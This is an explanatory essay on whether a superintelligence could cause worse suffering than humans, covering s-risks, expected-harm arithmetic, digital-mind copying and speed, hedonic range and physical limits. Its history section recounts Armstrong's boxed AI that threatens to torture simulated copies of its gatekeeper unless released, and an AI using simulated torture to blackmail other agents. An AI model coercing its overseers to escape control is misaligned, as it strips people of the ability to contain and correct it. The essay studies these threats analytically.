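# Whether a superintelligence could inflict worse suffering than humans can, and how threats of such suffering should be weighed

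## The question and the quantities it involves

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Since the late 2000s, philosophers and writers on AI have argued about whether such an AI could make someone suffer more than any human torturer, and how seriously to take its threats to do so. Much of the argument has taken place on internet forums rather than in journals.

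In June 2020 a forum user asked, "Is there a maximum level of suffering that could intentionally be achieved?" The user imagined a malevolent superintelligence that runs computers on the entire energy output of a star and uses them to make humans suffer. Could it keep increasing a victim's capacity for pain without limit, or would each additional unit of computing power add less pain than the one before?

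Six people posted answers, but not all of them addressed the same question. One argued that a finite region of the universe can hold only a finite amount of pain, because pain requires information and information takes up space and energy. That limit could still be far above any pain humans know. Another guessed that a human brain can register only so much pain unless someone has modified it. A third instead discussed how far the mere possibility of hell should outweigh a person's other concerns.

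### Terms

The victim is the being that suffers or would suffer, and the inflicting agent is the person or AI that causes the suffering or threatens to. A victim may be a human, an animal or a digital mind, meaning one that runs on computer hardware. Nobody knows whether a digital mind could be conscious, but the arguments about simulated victims assume that it could.

Intensity is how bad an experience is at a single moment. Subjective duration is how long the experience lasts for the one who has it. For a human, this roughly matches clock time, but a digital mind could run faster than a brain. If it ran at a thousand times the human rate, it would live through about six weeks in an hour. Intensity and subjective duration together make up severity, which is how bad the suffering is for one victim. Scale is the number of victims.

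A mind's hedonic range is the span from the worst to the best experience it can have. A ceiling is a maximum intensity that a given mind cannot exceed, so the ceiling on suffering lies at the bottom of the hedonic range. In these terms, the forum user was asking whether minds have ceilings, and whether a superintelligence could get past one by altering the mind.

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is defined by its scale as well as its severity. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as a risk of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far more than has occurred in Earth's whole history. Max Daniel (2017), in the introductory talk *S-risks*, instead counts only amounts that are significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future. If the future will contain a great deal of suffering anyway, an event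 could meet the first definition but not Daniel's.

"Astronomical" suffering could involve a very large number of minds. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, so the suffering of even a small unhappy fraction would outweigh every atrocity on record. An s-risk could therefore consist entirely of pain at intensities already familiar on Earth. The definition would ordinarily exclude a single victim, even one in unprecedented pain. Sotala and Gloor's chart, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, plots severity against the number of people affected. It classes both one person's death and the extinction of everyone as "terminal". A more severe category, "hellish", covers prolonged torture followed by death for one person and a "global hellscape" for everyone.

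S-risks can arise without anyone wanting suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, uses Tobias Baumann's classification, in which suffering is agential if someone inflicts it intentionally, incidental if it is a by-product of other goals, and natural if no agent plays a part. A threat, which is a declared intention to cause harm unless the target meets a demand, belongs with the agential kind. Its credibility is how much reason the target has to believe the agent would carry it out.

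### Could it, would it, and how much to care

Discussions of this subject often treat three questions as one. The first is whether a superintelligence could cause worse suffering than humans can, which depends on facts about minds, bodies and machines. The second is whether it would, which depends on its goals and what it stands to gain. The third is how much the target of such a threat should care. That is a question for ethics and decision theory, and answering either of the first two does not settle it.

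What people could do can differ greatly from what they would do. Most people, for example, could hurt others much more than they do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* (2018), a podcast interview, Kaj Sotala attributed part of the difference to empathy. He said that people will cause serious suffering when it is the easiest way to get what they want, but that many still try to avoid causing unnecessary suffering. An AI without anything like empathy would lack that restraint, but it would not necessarily have any reason to hurt anyone.

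Sotala and Gloor hold that a risk is worth working on only if the outcome is severe enough, it is reasonably probable, and the work can reduce its severity or probability. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, illustrated each condition with a case that fails it. Losing a hair next week is nearly certain but does not matter. The death of the universe matters, but perhaps nobody can do anything about it. A stranger in the street might threaten to simulate 10^40 suffering minds unless given a million dollars, which would be terrible but is wildly improbable. Philosophers call this kind of threat a Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims power over a harm so vast that even a tiny probability of it seems to oblige the target to pay.

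### Whose intelligence, and power over whom

The claim that suffering gets worse as intelligence rises may mean that a more intelligent agent can hurt the same victim more, or that a more intelligent victim can suffer more at the hands of the same agent. The evidence for one has little bearing on the other, and a superintelligence that tormented an ordinary human would test only the claim about agents. The two are most easily confused when an AI builds its own victims, because it could then choose what sort of mind they have. Sotala and Gloor mention that future technology may allow states of mind worse than present biology permits. That possibility concerns how the victim is made, and an agent of modest intelligence could exploit it too if somebody else had already built the technology.

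Intelligence also differs from power over the victim, which means control of the victim's body or surroundings or, for a digital mind, of the hardware that runs it. A prison guard of average ability has power over an inmate that a genius on another continent lacks. Administrators of a computer that runs a digital mind have nearly complete power over that mind, whatever their intelligence. A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world would have very little power over the people in it.

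Intelligence can be a means to power. The Future of Life Institute interview lists some advantages software has over people, including that it can copy itself easily, rewrite itself quickly and run at digital rather than biological speed. Sotala's larger concern was that a superintelligence might establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agent that in effect controls the world. No police force or rival state would then remain to interrupt it, whereas every human torturer so far has faced that risk. But this argument is about how an AI might gain and keep control of its victims, not about how intense their suffering could then become.

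### Expected harm

A working formula keeps the quantities apart:

Expected harm = probability that the agent has the power × probability that it uses it × intensity × subjective duration × number of victims

The second probability is the chance that the agent inflicts the suffering, given that it can. If the intensity varies, the formula uses its average over the subjective duration.

Suppose an AI threatens a thousand victims with ten subjective years each of pain twice as intense as the worst a human can now feel. The target of the threat thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the AI has the power it claims, and a one in a hundred chance that it would use that power if it had it. The threatened suffering is 2 × 10 × 1,000, or the equivalent of 20,000 years of the worst present human pain. The two probabilities multiply to one in 100,000, so the expected harm is 0.2 years, or about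 ten weeks of that pain for one person.

For a target deciding whether to give in, expected harm matters only to the extent that giving in would change it. If compliance in the same example would lower the chance of use from one in a hundred to one in two hundred, it would reduce the expected harm by 0.1 of a year. If the agent would hurt the victims either way, or was never going to, giving in would prevent no harm. The formula also leaves out the downsides of compliance, which may be very serious if the AI is demanding its own release.

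Multiplying intensity, duration and number of victims is only a first approximation. It treats doubling the intensity as equivalent to doubling the number of victims, and an hour of pain for each of a thousand people as equivalent to a thousand hours for one person. It also requires a scale on which one pain can be twice as bad as another. Ordinary pain ratings don't provide one, since nobody has shown that an 8 out of 10 is twice as bad as a 4.

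Some ethical views conflict with the multiplication even if the scale is perfect. Sotala and Gloor describe a common intuition that no number of minor pains could add up to something worse than an instant of torture. They also discuss prioritarianism, the view that a given improvement matters more the worse off its recipient is, which would give the most severe suffering more weight than the simple product does. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and suffering across everyone, can more or less accept the formula.

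The factors also do not vary independently. Greater intelligence might make an AI more likely to have power over its victims but less likely to use that power to hurt them, so the product of the factors need not rise with intelligence just because one of them does.

### How the question developed

The earliest of these discussions were about probability and numbers, and had little to do with how bad pain can get. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill more people than anyone could write out in digits. Yudkowsky feared that if the target of such a threat were an AI that multiplied probabilities by stakes, the threat would override everything else. Bostrom later recast the problem as a dialogue in which a mugger talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet with an offer of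 magic.

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described a thought experiment in which the AI makes the threat. The AI is in a "box", a computer that can reach the world only through a text terminal, and a man called Dave can release it. After failing to persuade him, the AI threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of Dave inside itself and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years. Every copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and live through the same conversation, and the torture will begin only if the copies refuse to let the AI out. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

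That last detail gives Dave reason to fear for himself as well as for the copies, because each copy has the same memories and evidence as he does. If there were three million copies (a made-up figure) and Dave thought himself equally likely to be any one of the 3,000,001, his chance of being the original would be about one in three million. The philosopher Adam Elga had defended this rule of equal belief in 2004 with the case of Dr. Evil, who learns that a duplicate of him now exists and will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender.

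Readers of Armstrong's post objected that an AI that knew a man only through a text terminal would hardly have enough information to copy him, and that it might lack the computing power to run millions of copies before he cut the electricity. They also pointed out that once he had refused, the AI would gain nothing by torturing the copies. Yudkowsky replied that he would always press the reset button, so any AI able to simulate him would know the threat was pointless. Armstrong also asked readers to suppose they knew the AI was trustworthy, which rules out a bluff but does not give the AI a reason to threaten someone who will certainly reset it.

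The case shows that a threat may depend very little on the intensity of the suffering. Armstrong's AI has complete power over the minds it runs, though almost none over the outside world. Several million copies, each suffering for a thousand subjective years, would suffer for several billion subjective years in total. The threat would be appalling even if no moment of that suffering were worse than what human torturers have already inflicted. The forum question of 2020 concerns intensity, which Armstrong's AI never mentions.

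Later work has used the same uncertainty to encourage cooperation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers two AI agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Before the agents choose, they watch a simulation of themselves playing. An agent that cannot tell whether it is real or simulated has a motive to cooperate, because its real opponent may be watching and may respond with the same choice.

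Writing about suffering on a vast scale developed at the same time as these puzzles. Brian Tomasik, who writes essays on reducing suffering, was describing futures full of simulated suffering by 2011. From the mid-2010s, the Foundational Research Institute, where Daniel, Sotala and Gloor all worked, developed the idea of s-risks into a research programme. Deliberate cruelty was only part of its subject. In the 2018 interview, Perry summed up the causes as ignorance and efficiency, and thought malevolence perhaps less likely. Sotala did mention, however, an AI that might torture simulated minds to blackmail another agent.

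There are three positions on how an agent's intelligence affects the suffering it inflicts. The first is that a more intelligent agent could inflict worse suffering, because it could increase the intensity, subjective duration and number of victims beyond what humans can achieve. The second is that the victim's mind limits how intense suffering can be, so beyond some point a more intelligent agent couldn't make any moment worse. The third is that a more capable AI would cause less suffering, because it would have better ways of getting what it wants and so less use for hurting anyone. The third position is about what an AI would do, while the first two are about what it could do, so a person can consistently hold the third along with either of the others.

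## The case that a more intelligent agent could inflict worse suffering

### What limits human cruelty

A human torturer can make a victim suffer only while the victim is alive and conscious. Victims also adapt to some prolonged conditions, so their suffering may be less intense in the tenth year than in the first. The torturer has to judge what the victim feels from speech and behaviour, so he cannot tell how close the victim is to the worst experience that person could have.

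People who think a superintelligence could do worse point out that these limits come from how human bodies work and how little people know of one another's minds, not from laws of nature. An agent that could alter or build minds might overcome them all. A more intelligent agent would be more likely to have that ability, so greater intelligence would make worse suffering possible.

Death and unconsciousness limit the subjective duration of suffering, adaptation lowers its average intensity over a long period, and the torturer's ignorance keeps its intensity below the victim's ceiling, if the victim has one. An agent without these limits could hold a victim for a very long time near the worst state the victim's mind allows. To make that state worse, it would have to extend the victim's hedonic range, and the claim that it could do so is separate and more speculative.

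Any argument that relies on suffering lasting a very long time must assume that the victim's pain does not fade much. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pain begins at 10 units and halves every month as the victim adapts. Over the first year it adds up to about 14 unit-months, compared with 120 if it never faded. Another thousand years would add less than a hundredth of a unit-month, so an agent that kept its victim alive indefinitely but left this adaptation in place would add almost no suffering after the first year. Real adaptation is unlikely to be so regular or so complete.

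### Copying and speed

Much of the reasoning about how far digital minds could exceed human limits comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2020). *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such beings "utility monsters" in 1974 because they would gain far more from others' sacrifices than the others would lose. The paper lists nine ways in which digital minds could surpass humans as beneficiaries, and several of them also apply to suffering.

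Copying digital minds could multiply the number of victims. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and a copy of an adult mind would be an adult from the start, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby. Shulman and Bostrom argue that even if people could afford only a few digital minds at first, the population could soon grow exponentially until some other constraint stopped it. They cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. Parfit noted that a large enough population gives a similar total without requiring us to imagine such a life. Similarly, it is hard to imagine pain a million times worse than the worst human pain, but easy to understand how there could be a million victims.

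It is less clear that each copy would count as a separate victim. Shulman and Bostrom say in a footnote that an exact copy might be a new person or the same person running a second time. If it is the same person, a thousand identical minds with identical experiences might amount to fewer than a thousand victims, at least until their experiences began to differ.

Digital minds could also think faster than humans, because computer clocks tick millions of times more often than neurons fire and signals can travel faster through circuits than along nerves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. They hold that the benefit of a longer life should be measured in subjective time. If so, the duration of suffering should be too.

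Speed would also give rescuers less chance to interrupt the suffering in time. If the victim's mind ran at a thousand times human speed, a rescue that took three weeks would come after more than 57 subjective years. For the same reason, a human torturer's lifespan would place less of a limit on how long the victim could suffer.

Copying a mind and speeding it up would both require more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would at first take close to twice the hardware, with costs rising more steeply near the limits of technology. An agent with a fixed budget could therefore get roughly the same number of subjective years by running a thousand copies at human speed, which would increase the scale of the suffering, or by running one mind a thousand times faster, which would increase its severity.

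A digital mind might also need far less energy than a human body. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that could support one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then provide 120 times as many months of life, whether pleasant or miserable.

All of this applies directly to suffering, because an unhappy mind is as easy to copy or speed up as a happy one. *Digital Minds*, a survey of research questions by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024), uses Shulman and Bostrom's points to explain an earlier warning by Saad and Bradley that digital suffering "could quickly swamp" all the suffering of biological creatures in the planet's history. The survey also notes that digital minds are impossible on some theories of consciousness. If one of those theories is correct, copying or speeding up software would produce no suffering, and an agent would have to use living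 brains, which are harder to copy or speed up.

### Hedonic range

Shulman and Bostrom divide the quality of experience into hedonic skew and hedonic range. Hedonic skew is how much time a mind spends in different parts of the range of pleasure and pain that humans already have. Boredom and tolerance reduce human pleasures when they continue or repeat, and a digital mind might not have these mechanisms. The equivalent for suffering would be a mind that did not adapt to pain. Hedonic range is more speculative, because it concerns experiences that no human brain can have.

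Their argument for a wider range comes from evolution. They suppose that the intensity of a pleasure or pain corresponds to how strongly it makes an animal act. Natural selection should then tune intensities to produce roughly the amount of effort that leaves the most offspring. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce. No single meal matters as much, since starvation takes weeks, and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. Evolution may therefore have favored pain from injury that is more intense, second for second, than any pleasure.

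Shulman and Bostrom conclude that engineers could design minds with pleasures as intense as the worst torments. Existing pain makes this easier to believe because it shows that nervous systems can produce feelings that strong. Their only further claim about suffering is that bliss or misery further outside human experience "might also be possible".

The evolutionary argument therefore supports greater pleasure more strongly than greater pain. It suggests that pleasure could become as intense as pain already is, but no known experience exceeds the worst human pain. But the idea that natural selection set the intensity of pain by its usefulness still applies. A smoke alarm is made loud enough to wake a sleeping household, so its volume does not show how loud a sound can be. Pain may likewise have stopped intensifying in our ancestors because more of it would not have helped them survive. A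 designer who did not care about the victim's survival might therefore be able to cause worse pain.

But the same reasoning could lead to the opposite conclusion. Since an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, selection may have pushed pain close to the most that a brain can produce. In that case, a designer could make pleasure much more intense but pain only slightly more so. Evolutionary theory gives us reason to expect pain to be strong enough to be useful, but we can't infer from it how much stronger pain could become.

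Shulman and Bostrom say that some ethical views provide strong reasons not to create digital minds with "enormous negative welfare", even if existing humans have to give up a lot to avoid it, and they recommend measures against the efficient production of "superhumanly bad lives". But a life could be superhumanly bad because it was superhumanly long, so neither remark implies that pain could be superhumanly intense.

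A mind's size might matter too. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds ranging from insect-like ones to ones with more computing throughput than today's entire human population. If a mind's capacity for welfare grows faster than the resources needed to build it, a fixed amount of resources supports the most welfare in a few giant minds. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds are the better use of those resources. They suspect it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the best choice. In the first case, an agent that wanted to cause as much suffering as possible would do best with a few victims who each suffered far more than a human could. In the second, it would cause more total suffering with huge numbers of victims, even though each might suffer less than a human.

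Shulman and Bostrom expect radical changes to a human's emotional life to be more costly than designing a digital mind from scratch, partly because they might require brain surgery or elaborate drug treatment. Such changes could also destroy the person's identity. If an AI had to change someone that much to carry out a personal threat, the pain would be felt by a different person from the one it had threatened.

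### Pearce and Turchin

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, believes that biology determines how intense pleasure and suffering can be, and that people will learn to redesign that range. In an interview with Sentience Research, he called every child born today an untested genetic experiment, prone to a lifetime of distress, and urged prospective parents to use "benign code". He hopes that redesign will eventually remove the molecular basis of unpleasant experience, so that nobody could suffer.

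Pearce has also warned that people could use the same mastery of pleasure and pain to create suffering beyond the human range. He illustrates the idea of a wider range with pleasure, imagining a scale on which the members of one civilisation live between +20 and +30 and those of another between +90 and +100. The first group has no real insight into the lives of the second. "With pleasure as with pain," he writes, "more is different", meaning that a large enough increase in intensity would produce a different kind of experience, which people who had never had it could not imagine. The comparison assumes that such states are possible.

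Abolishing suffering, as Pearce hopes to do, would mean removing something that brains already have, whereas the suffering he warns of, beyond the human range, would require brains or other minds to do something they have never been known to do. Someone could accept that genes influence how much people suffer without accepting that redesign could make suffering worse without limit.

In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin makes the most extreme claim, that "potentially infinite sufferings" could occur if a superintelligent AI had the wrong goal or used human torture to bargain with other AIs. He thinks such an AI might do things worse than anything humans can imagine, because a digital mind would be almost immortal, so death would provide no escape, and because the AI could keep increasing the mind's capacity for pain forever.

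On this account, the pain would be finite at every moment but would never stop growing. Even pain of constant intensity would add up to an infinite total if it lasted forever, so the claim that the intensity keeps growing is an additional one. Turchin states it in a single sentence and does not argue for it. He later observes that the observable universe is limited in size and that an evil AI's computing resources would be limited too. If more intense pain takes more computing, that limit would eventually stop the increase.

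His claim about death covers two cases. A digital mind that nobody deletes could last as long as its hardware ran. A human who had died would be in danger only if an AI could re-create that person. Turchin assumes that it could, because he holds that a copy with someone's memories is that person. He accepts that if identity depends on continuity of consciousness instead, "hostile resurrection" is impossible and death does protect people.

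On Turchin's memory-based view of identity, a later moment belongs to the same person as long as it includes the memory of the moment before, so an AI's victim could remain the same person through a long series of changes. Shulman and Bostrom, by contrast, worry that radical change could destroy a person's identity.

Turchin adds that the badness of suffering depends on whether it seems inescapable, as well as on its intensity and duration. He defines unbearable pain as a combination of intensity, duration and expected endlessness so bad that a person would rationally choose death. The formula for expected harm has no separate factor for endlessness, but one could count the victim's despair as part of the intensity. A victim who expected no release would then suffer more at every moment, even if the physical pain were the same.

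Turchin starts from the possibility of infinite suffering and tries to show that even this could be cured. He proposes that a benevolent AI could create a thousand versions of a victim's next moment in which the pain has stopped, so that the victim should be almost certain of experiencing one of them. This depends on his view of identity and his assumption that evil AIs are very rare compared with benevolent ones. He concludes that the danger is no reason to halt technological progress.

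### A worked example

A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much each factor contributes. Suppose one digital victim suffers for one calendar year. An agent then runs the victim a thousand times faster, copies it until there are a thousand victims, and makes their pain ten times as intense.

| Situation | Subjective years of suffering | Equivalent years at the original intensity |
|---|---|---|
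| One victim at human speed | 1 | 1 |
| One victim at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 copies at that speed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 copies at that speed, with pain ten times as intense | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Speed and copying together multiply the suffering by a million, and intensity multiplies it by ten. Someone who thinks that pain cannot exceed the human maximum would reject only the last row, and would still have to accept that one calendar year could contain a million years of suffering.

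Each victim in the third row suffers for a thousand subjective years, which is more than twelve 80-year lifetimes. That is far more severe than anything a human torturer has inflicted on one person, although no single moment is worse. An AI could therefore cause more severe suffering without making it more intense, provided that digital minds can suffer and can run this fast.

The other assumptions matter a great deal. If the pain halved every subjective month, as in the earlier example, the million years would be equivalent to about 120 years at the original intensity. If a thousand identical copies counted as one victim, the total would fall to a thousand years. And if hardware needs grew roughly in proportion to speed, the agent would need about a million times the hardware that runs one mind at human speed.

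A tenfold rise in the intensity of suffering is also harder to define than a thousand copies of a suffering mind. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar difficulty with the strength of preferences. In standard utility theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten does not change any of its choices, so choices alone cannot show that one agent's preferences are ten times as strong as another's. Comparing pains in two differently built minds would require some common measure.

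### Whether the argument is about intelligence

Every step of the worked example depends on power over the victims, which an agent can have without great intelligence. Copying a mind requires access to it and hardware for the copies. Speeding it up takes more hardware, and changing what it can feel requires the ability to rewrite it.

Much of what Mogensen and colleagues fear would come from humans. They think people will probably treat at least some digital minds as mere tools, and will do so on a large scale if such minds become numerous. People might manipulate, modify, copy and destroy them with no more concern than they show for characters in a computer game. If any of those minds suffered for a thousand subjective years, humans would have caused more severe suffering than any torturer in history, without the involvement of a superintelligence.

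The argument shows that the severity of suffering could grow with an agent's power over the victim's mind. It supports a conclusion about intelligence only if intelligence brings such power, which is plausible. No one today knows how to turn a living brain into software, but a superintelligence might work it out. It might also be better at acquiring energy and hardware. Once the technology existed, though, an agent with a great deal of hardware could inflict more suffering than a more intelligent agent with very little.

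The severity of the suffering an AI could inflict need not rise steadily with its intelligence. A small gain in ability might let it take control of the hardware that runs a digital mind, which would sharply increase the harm it could do. Once it had complete control, a much larger gain might make little difference.

To isolate the effect of intelligence, suppose two agents have the same technology, hardware and victims, but one is far more intelligent. That agent could write more efficient software and so run more minds, or faster ones, on the same machines. It would also understand its victims better, which could let it bring each mind closer to the most intense suffering that mind can feel. If, to use made-up numbers, the less intelligent agent could reach 60 per cent of that limit and the more intelligent one 100 per cent, the intensity would increase by two thirds. Understanding the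 same mind even better would not increase it further.

Going further would mean redesigning the mind to have a wider hedonic range, and intelligence might matter most here. Mogensen and colleagues think digital minds could conceivably have more intense pleasant or unpleasant experiences than any living creature has now. But they also say that few theories of what makes an experience feel good or bad are general enough to apply to a machine. A digital mind might even be conscious without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant. An agent trying to create worse suffering would need a theory that applies to machines to know whether it had succeeded, because a mind could show every outward sign of extreme pain and feel nothing. A superintelligence would be more likely than a human to find such a theory, but the theory wouldn't help if no possible mind could suffer more intensely than a human.

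## The case that the victim's mind sets a ceiling

Some people think that the worst pain a mind can feel depends only on that mind, however intelligent the agent inflicting the pain is. The main difficulty with this view is that a superintelligence might alter the victim's mind.

### Pain as a priority signal

Pain makes an animal stop what it is doing and deal with an injury. A mild ache competes for the animal's attention with hunger and other demands, while a stronger pain takes up more of it. If the intensity of a pain is simply its share of the animal's attention, no pain could be more intense than one that takes up all of it.

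The Welfare Footprint Project, which measures animal suffering, grades pain partly by its effect on attention. It calls a pain disabling when the animal cannot take its mind off it. Excruciating pain is worse and causes risky or seemingly irrational behaviour, perhaps because the animal stops caring about anything but the immediate future. A commenter described this scale under Mathers's forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique of Shulman and Bostrom. The commenter doubted that behaviour could reveal any grade beyond excruciating, except perhaps through an even greater disregard for the future.

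But two pains might each take up all of someone's attention and still differ in how bad they feel, just as two ovens at different temperatures can both read 300 degrees on a thermometer that goes no higher. The argument therefore works only if intensity and share of attention are the same thing, and nobody has shown that they are.

In a footnote replying to the argument, Shulman and Bostrom grant that a state that overrides all of a mind's other concerns might look like the maximum possible intensity. But they suggest that a larger mind that is "more conscious" could contain "a greater amount" of maximally intense experience. Something about the experience could then keep growing even after its intensity reached a ceiling. They do not explain what it would mean for one mind to contain more of an experience than another, but Bostrom had written about a related question in 2006.

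### Quantity of experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would create no new pain, so nobody could object to the copying on that ground. The universe is also quite likely infinite, in which case every possible brain state already occurs somewhere by chance. If identical brains shared an experience in such a universe, nobody could cause any pain, because every pain would already exist.

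Bostrom distinguishes the number of experiences from the number of people, since one person might have two identical experiences at once. If he is right, a thousand identical suffering minds contain a thousand times as much pain as one, even if they all count as the same person.

He then asks when one experience becomes two. In one thought experiment, a computer made of copper wires runs a conscious mind. Someone slides a sheet of insulation lengthwise down the middle of every wire and component, then moves the two halves apart. Bostrom thinks a second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to its own inputs. Until then, the thick wires belong to a single computer. He also considers a machine in which every component has a twin but the overall wiring stays the same. That adds no experience, because the twinned parts are far too simple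 to support any by themselves. So bulkier hardware does not by itself make a mind feel more.

The quantity of experience need not be a whole number. Bostrom imagines a computer whose parts are slightly random but which, by luck, runs the mind's program perfectly. If the parts were completely random, a correct run would be a coincidence and there would be no experience. He finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact degree of randomness, so he concludes that its quantity falls gradually as randomness increases, and that a machine could produce 0.85 of an experience. A pain that fell from 1 unit to 0.3 would feel the same to the subject. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has it than when two do.

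Quantity in this sense is therefore a matter of scale. Bostrom says it could be called "intensity" but warns that the word would mislead, since an intense pain feels different from a mild one. A mind with a thousand units of the worst possible pain would be like a thousand victims, and it would feel no worse than a mind with one unit. An agent could get the same result by copying the victim. If this is all the footnote means by "a greater amount", it does not remove the ceiling on intensity.

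### Whether a larger mind suffers more

*Experience size* (2024), by the philosopher and economist Philip Trammell, gives the idea of a larger mind another meaning. When someone with one eye closed opens it, the field of vision gets wider, and the things already in view do not seem to shrink. Trammell thinks that experience as a whole can be larger or smaller in the same way. An ache in both arms is worse than an ache in one, even if neither arm hurts more than the one did alone. He proposes that how bad an experience is depends on the intensities in all its parts, so a larger experience could be worse without being more intense anywhere. The subject can feel this difference, unlike a difference in Bostrom's quantity. Trammell notes that artificial minds only slightly "bigger" than ours might have a much greater capacity for welfare.

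Trammell tests the idea on patients whose surgeons have cut the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. There is strong evidence that each half then has its own stream of experience. Bob Fischer, who led a project to compare the welfare of different species, thinks that each stream can suffer about as intensely as the whole person could before. By Trammell's illustrative figures, Fischer's view implies that an ice bath is 1.98 times as bad for such a patient as for anyone else. Trammell's own view implies 0.99 times, because each stream feels only half the body. He finds it suspicious that cutting a brain in two could nearly double the suffering in it.

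A commenter objected that only the sensory part of pain, which tells us where it hurts, is spread out like a picture. The unpleasantness may be a single overall feeling, in which case a larger field of sensation would not make it worse. Trammell answered that people plainly feel pain in one hand and not the other. But he concedes that severe pains may interfere with each other, which makes simple addition less plausible. This matters for the ceiling because when one pain already takes up all of someone's attention, a second seems least likely to add as much suffering as it would alone.

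Brian Tomasik is undecided in *Is brain size morally relevant*. He says large brains may matter more because they do more things in parallel, and because the areas most involved in pleasure are about a thousand times larger in humans than in rodents. But he also argues that what matters to an animal may be a signal's strength relative to its other signals. In his example, Harry is exercising to music, and his brain produces 500 "I like this" messages while 500 neurons signal pain in his knee. He wonders whether to stop. When only 50 neurons signal pain, he hardly notices. Sam, a snail with only five "I like this" messages, recoils at once from a shock that also produces 50 pain messages.

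Carl Shulman replied that if all of Harry's feelings became ten times weaker, Harry could still make most of his choices but would remember his earlier feelings as stronger and richer. The signals' relative strengths would be the same, so something else must have changed. Tomasik answered that Sam would say the same if his own feelings weakened, so the comparison shows only that each can notice a change from his own starting point.

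If only relative strength matters, the worst pain of every mind is equally bad, and enlarging a victim's mind would not make its worst pain any worse. The same view implies that a wrong guess by a computer processor about which instructions come next is as bad as the worst suffering of a zebra. The circuit that makes these guesses, called a branch predictor, can only be right or wrong, so each wrong guess is its worst possible outcome. Hardly anyone thinks the two are equally bad. One could exclude systems below some minimum complexity, but Tomasik prefers a weight that rises gradually with complexity to a sharp cutoff.

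Nobody knows how much more the worst pain would count in a larger mind. Tomasik imagines a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at any time. A punch in the face raises that to 200,000, so it adds 100,000 units of suffering rather than a million. That increase equals the number of parts raised to the power of 5/6, though he says the figures are contrived. The forum post *On moral scaling laws* describes a case in which experience arises from combinations of parts with different roles, so that moral weight depends on the product of their numbers, though each interaction might count for less in a larger mind. The worst pain of a mind 100 times the size of a human one would count the same as ours if only relative strength matters, about 46 times as much with Tomasik's exponent, 100 times as much if weight is proportional to size, and 10,000 times as much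 if weight depends on the product of the numbers of two kinds of part.

### Physical limits

A larger mind needs more matter and energy, regardless of how suffering grows with the size of a mind. Physics limits how much information a given amount of matter can hold and how much computing a given amount of energy can power.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found the limit on information in 1981. For a region that fits inside a sphere of radius R and contains total energy E, including the energy of its mass, the maximum is

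number of bits = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a sphere with the size and mass of a human brain, this comes to about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. A region with a finite number of bits has a finite number of possible states. If what a mind feels depends on its physical state, and no state is infinitely bad, then one of those states must be the worst, or several must tie for it. So every mind of limited size and energy has a ceiling, though the formula gives no clue as to how bad the worst state is.

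Under Rolf Landauer's 1961 principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. According to *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), an average modern computer uses millions of times more than this, so engineers can improve efficiency a great deal before they reach the limit. A computer could also save energy by running at a lower temperature, or perhaps by avoiding operations that erase information, since the limit applies only to those.

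In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd calculated how powerful a computer could be if the laws of physics were its only limit. His "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It would perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on 10^31 bits, at a temperature of about a billion degrees. Nobody knows how to build anything like it. If a human brain performed the equivalent of 10^20 operations a second (a made-up figure), the laptop would perform more than 10^30 times as many.

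A star's energy output also shows how far a physical limit could exceed human suffering. Suppose each of the 10^25 minds in Sotala and Gloor's estimate had a human capacity for pain, and an agent instead used all their energy on one mind. If the intensity of its pain grew in proportion to the energy, it could reach 10^25 times the human maximum. If each tenfold increase in energy added only one more human maximum (a made-up rule), it would reach about 26 times. If a pain that takes up all of a mind's attention is the worst possible, the extra energy would add nothing. The result therefore depends on how a mind turns energy into pain, which we do not know from physics.

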